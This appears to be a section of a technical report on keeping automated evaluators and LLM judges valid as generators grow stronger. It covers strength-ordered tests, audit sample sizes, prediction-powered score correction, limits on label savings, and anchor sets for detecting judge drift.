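Nobody can collect human labels for the outputs of a generator that has not been built. A developer can choose a test that resembles the move to stronger generators before releasing the evaluator, and keep checking it against human judgments after release as those generators arrive.

### Testing on the strongest generators available

An ordinary held-out-generator test averages over generators of all strengths. A strength-ordered test keeps the strongest ones for the end:

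1. Measure each generator's strength without using the evaluator, for example by the share of questions it answers correctly according to a key.
2. Train and tune the evaluator on the weaker generators only.
3. Test it on each of the stronger generators separately, with questions it has not seen.
4. Plot the true positive rate and the true negative rate against strength. They need separate lines because, as *Variation in Verification* showed, one can rise while the other falls.
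5. Train the version for release on all the generators.

The developer can skip the training steps for a general-purpose judge. The design resembles the release-date splits used for image detectors but sorts generators by skill instead of age. Singh and colleagues used a simple version with two groups.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) reports a similar test on computer programs. Its verifiers read two to five programs by the same model and pick the only fully correct one, without running any of them. The training programs came from four small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and the test programs came from larger, stronger models in the same four families, such as Llama 3.1 70B. The accuracy of twelve verifiers fell by an average of 5.2 points when they moved to the stronger models' programs. The best verifier fell from 88.0% to 83.7%, compared with 32% for guessing.

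The researchers call this robust, but their test excluded near misses, which are likely to be more common among a stronger generator's mistakes. Every wrong program in the test failed at least half of its test cases, as in the training data. On a separate set of the weak models' wrong programs, which passed 70% to 90% of their test cases, the best verifier scored only 66.8%. If a stronger model's remaining mistakes are mostly near misses like these, the real loss could be much larger than four points. A developer should therefore test on the strong generators' mistakes without filtering them, or report results for obvious and subtle mistakes separately.

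The main expense is an extra training run for each split. *Aletheia*'s best recipe cost about $37 per training step, while a simpler one cost $7 but was 6.7 points less accurate on average. Testing the cheap recipe and releasing the expensive one would be risky, because the drop on stronger generators ranged from 4.4 to 8.5 points among verifiers of the same size trained in different ways.

### How far a trend can be projected

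Take again the five invented generators that solve 20% to 60% of the problems, on which an evaluator's accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 82%. A straight line through the five figures reaches 76% for a future generator that solves 90%. If each figure has a random error with standard deviation s, the standard error of the projection is

s × √(1/k + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where k is the number of generators, xᵢ are their strengths, x̄ is the average strength, and x is the strength of the future generator. The second term grows with the square of the distance from the average. Here the standard error is 1.6 times s. With 500 pairs per generator, s is about 1.6 points, so the 95% margin is about five points either way.

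That margin assumes that, with unlimited data, the generators would lie exactly on the line. But real generators of similar strength can differ a great deal, as Fiedler found with two models answering biology questions. If accuracy on each generator also typically departs from the line by three points, and the developer has to estimate that scatter from only five generators, the margin grows to roughly 20 points. The projection then ranges from 56% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use.

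Labelling more answers hardly helps, since even unlimited labels would leave a margin of about 18 points. Spreading the same 2,500 pairs over 20 generators would cut the margin to about 11 points.

An evaluator's agreement with people can be very uncertain even for existing systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between people's ranking of summarisation systems and that of ROUGE-2, a metric that counts shared word pairs. ROUGE-2 could therefore rank systems much as people do, or its ranking could be almost unrelated to theirs.

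According to *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021), such intervals apply only to inputs and systems distributed like those in the sample. A generator with a new architecture may not be. For example, Wang and colleagues' image detector was close to chance on Latent Diffusion. A trend fitted to its results on GANs would have suggested that it would do well on the next generator, and adding more GANs would have made that wrong projection look more certain.

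A partial remedy is to leave out the whole family of generators least like the others and report that result beside the trend. *Aletheia* could not show the effect of a different family because its strong models were larger versions of its weak ones. Neither test covers generators trained to raise the evaluator's score. To test those, the developer has to train one and have people check its outputs.

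### Repeating the human check

After an evaluator is released, the most direct way to test it is to repeat the original validation on new generators. The developer draws a random sample of the new outputs, has people label them without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, and checks whether the verdicts match the labels as often as they did at release.

A small audit can easily miss a real decline. If p₁ is the agreement at release and p₂ is the lower agreement the developer wants to be able to detect, the number of labelled items needed in each period is about

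n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 85% to 80%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

| Fall in agreement | Labelled items needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | 250 |
| 85% to 80% | 900 |
| 85% to 83% | 5,300 |
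| 85% to 84% | 20,600 |

An audit of 100 items, which is all that many teams could afford, would therefore detect only a collapse.

An audit should also check the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects, because it can fall while overall agreement rises. Detecting a fall from 80% to 65% takes about 135 wrong answers in each period. To get them, the audit must sample about 225 answers per period from a generator that is wrong 60% of the time, but about 1,350 from one that is wrong 10% of the time.

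The original human graders are also hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests how well AI models make business decisions, relies on expert graders. It warns that new experts would give different numbers and that the organisation gradually loses access to the original ones, so adding newer models eventually means repeating the whole study. Because human standards drift, each audit should include some old outputs for the current raters to label again.

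### Correcting scores with human labels

The labels from an audit can also correct the evaluator's scores. Suppose an evaluator accepts 84% of a new chatbot's 10,000 answers. People then label another 400 of its answers, chosen at random. The evaluator accepts 83% of these and people accept 78%, so the evaluator is about five points too generous. The corrected score is 79%. In general,

corrected score = average evaluator score on unlabelled answers + average of (human score − evaluator score) on labelled answers

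Statisticians call this prediction-powered estimation. The estimate is right on average even if the evaluator is badly biased, because the human labels measure the evaluator's bias on this particular generator. A refined version multiplies the evaluator's scores by a weight, which is close to zero if those scores are unrelated to the human scores. With the best weight and plenty of unlabelled answers, the developer needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as she would without the evaluator, where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the human scores.

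Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) extended the method to comparisons between two translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* For each text, they subtract one system's human score from the other's, then do the same with the metric scores. The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between these two sets of differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. Having both systems translate the same texts was generally more efficient than using separate texts. Even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save labels, because the method can give its scores a negative weight.

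Correcting an evaluator's scores with expert labels is much safer than trusting its raw scores as it ages. As the evaluator loses validity, the corrected score becomes less precise but does not become biased. The correction needs a minimum number of expert labels, however. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 because correction methods became unstable below that number. Its tests estimated the coefficients of a statistical model, so the minimum for a simple average may be different.

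### Reusing one model's correction for another

Collecting labels for every new generator is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the evaluator's errors once and reuse the correction. One method, which Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges, turns the formula for raw scores around:

true share correct = (share marked correct + TNR − 1) / J

where J = TPR + TNR − 1. If both rates stay the same from one generator to the next, the developer needs no new labels.

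If the rates change, dividing by J magnifies the resulting error. With a J of 0.25, a mismatch that shifts the raw score by three points shifts the corrected score by twelve. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction did even more harm with Mistral Large as the judge than with Gemma 4, putting the better model 33.0 points behind. Correcting each model with its own labels, using the prediction-powered method, put the better model ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

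Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with a confidence interval. A large difference rules out using the same correction for both models, but sharing one can still be unsafe when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, Gemma 4 31B had nearly the same J for both models, and their real accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still estimated a gap of 5.7 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

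Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a direct check in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Using one model's answers, they fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into estimates of an expensive grader's scores. For each new model, the developer collects 50 to 200 expensive grades and tests whether the converted scores match them on average. If they don't, the developer refits the curve or declines to report a score.

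They tested this on nearly 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 in place of human graders. A curve fitted to answers from Llama 3.3 70B passed the check for a repeat run, for the same model with a different system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version told to give poor answers, overrating those answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

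That is encouraging, but the failure was easy to catch. If errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 grades will usually reveal an average error of 0.06 but not one of 0.02. Developers often compare models whose scores differ by only 0.02. The check can also miss errors that cancel out, such as overrating essays and underrating code. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separate bands of scores as well as the average.

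Their method gave confidence intervals one-ninth as wide as the correction based on J when the labelled data and the test data had the same mix of outcomes. But when the better outcome made up 30% of the labelled data and about 51% of the test data, their estimates were 14 points too low, while the correction based on J was hardly affected. A stronger generator changes the mix by giving more good answers, and it may change the judge's error rates too, so both corrections need new labels before they can be used on it.

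### Why a judge can save at most half the labels

If each new generator needs its own human labels, a judge may still reduce how many are needed. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

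The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and so is every verdict.
- The method must be unbiased, meaning right on average whatever the judge's error rates are.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The judge agrees with the human standard at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The last condition is the important one, as an example shows. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The model and the judge then make ten mistakes each. The judge catches some of the model's wrong answers and misses the rest. Its own mistakes are the wrong answers it misses plus the right answers it rejects. Since both totals are ten, it must reject as many right answers as wrong ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. If the judge is less accurate than the model,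 more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

Each of the three judges in the table agrees with people on 90 of the 100 answers. The last column gives the number of human labels that, combined with unlimited verdicts from the judge, would be as informative as 1,000 human labels alone.

| Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Squared correlation with the truth | Human labels needed |
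|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 556 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 802 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The judge in the first row catches every error but saves fewer than half of the labels. The judge in the last row has the same agreement rate, but it accepts everything and saves no labels. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be useful.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee accurate raw scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overrate or underrate a model by up to ten points. In the worst case, it could reverse the ranking of two models that are almost 20 points apart.

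In practice the savings were often smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, leading models of the time could more than halve the number of labels needed only when they judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, the savings from using GPT-4 as a judge stayed within the limit for all six models.

The limit is looser if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could, at best, cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. Judges can be better when checking is much easier than answering, or when developers have plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. Having judges give probabilities instead of verdicts increased the savings on MMLU, but not beyond a half when the model was stronger than the judge.

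Landesberg and Narayan report costs 14 times lower than having GPT-5 grade every answer, though grading every answer would give a more precise result. They also reused one model's correction for four others. Their savings therefore don't contradict the limit, which applies when a developer can't assume that a correction carries over, as with a new and stronger generator.

### Replacing the judge

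A developer could keep the judge ahead of the generators by upgrading it. Large upgrades over a year or two have clearly helped, as the JudgeBench results showed, but the next available version may not be better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring versions of judges on three collections of paired answers. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

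Only two of the 18 upgrades brought a reliable gain, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. On LLMBar, a collection designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine MiniMax upgrades had a significant effect, and none changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Some may have brought gains too small for the tests to detect, since LLMBar has only 419 pairs. A developer should test a new judge on her own task before switching, particularly because a different judge was best on each collection.

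Asking one judge several times is not a good substitute for using a stronger judge. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five. Its votes were almost always wrong on the same pairs, so taking the majority could correct few errors.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicted that absolute scores would shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes. A developer can rescore older systems with the new judge only if they saved those systems' outputs, the exact prompt, and the old judge's raw replies. Yang and colleagues could not fully interpret their experiment with debates between judges because they had not recorded when the software failed to read a verdict and used a default instead.

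### Detecting a changed judge with an anchor set

A judge can also change without the developer's knowledge if another company runs it. If a product's scores fall, the developer cannot tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to separate the two using an anchor set, a collection of items and human labels that stay fixed.

While the judge grades new outputs, it also re-grades a random anchor item at regular intervals. The developer tracks the average gap between the judge's scores on these items and the human labels. Changes to the product cannot affect this gap, because the anchor items never change. If the gap moves by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

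Testing for a change after every new score increases the risk of a false alarm. When Li repeated a common statistical test on the most recent scores, it gave false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li instead uses a method that works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching ten times the original stake is at most 10%, however often the developer checks. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change.

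A second set of bets raises an alarm when the product's scores fall. If only this alarm goes off, the developer blames the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, she blames the judge, because its scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product.

Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The new judge gave slightly higher scores on most criteria, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchor items and one re-graded for every five new outputs, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 anchor items and one re-graded for every 20 outputs, it detected the switch in only 7% of runs. On ratings of summaries, the setup with 200 anchor items detected the same switch in 83% of runs.

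A stricter judge is a harder test because it makes a product look worse even when its quality has not fallen. When Li gave the original judge stricter instructions, the method correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. Half of these runs also included a real fall in quality, which the method does not report separately once it has flagged the judge. Excluding human labels, the larger setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything.

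An anchor set can't show whether an unchanged evaluator still grades new generators accurately. GenEval's object detector stayed the same for years, so it would have passed every anchor test while its error on the newest image generator grew to 17.7 points. If the gap between the evaluator's scores and human ratings stays steady on the anchor set but widens on fresh outputs, either the outputs or the raters have changed. The anchor items can serve as the old outputs that raters relabel in each audit, which also tests whether the frozen labels still hold.
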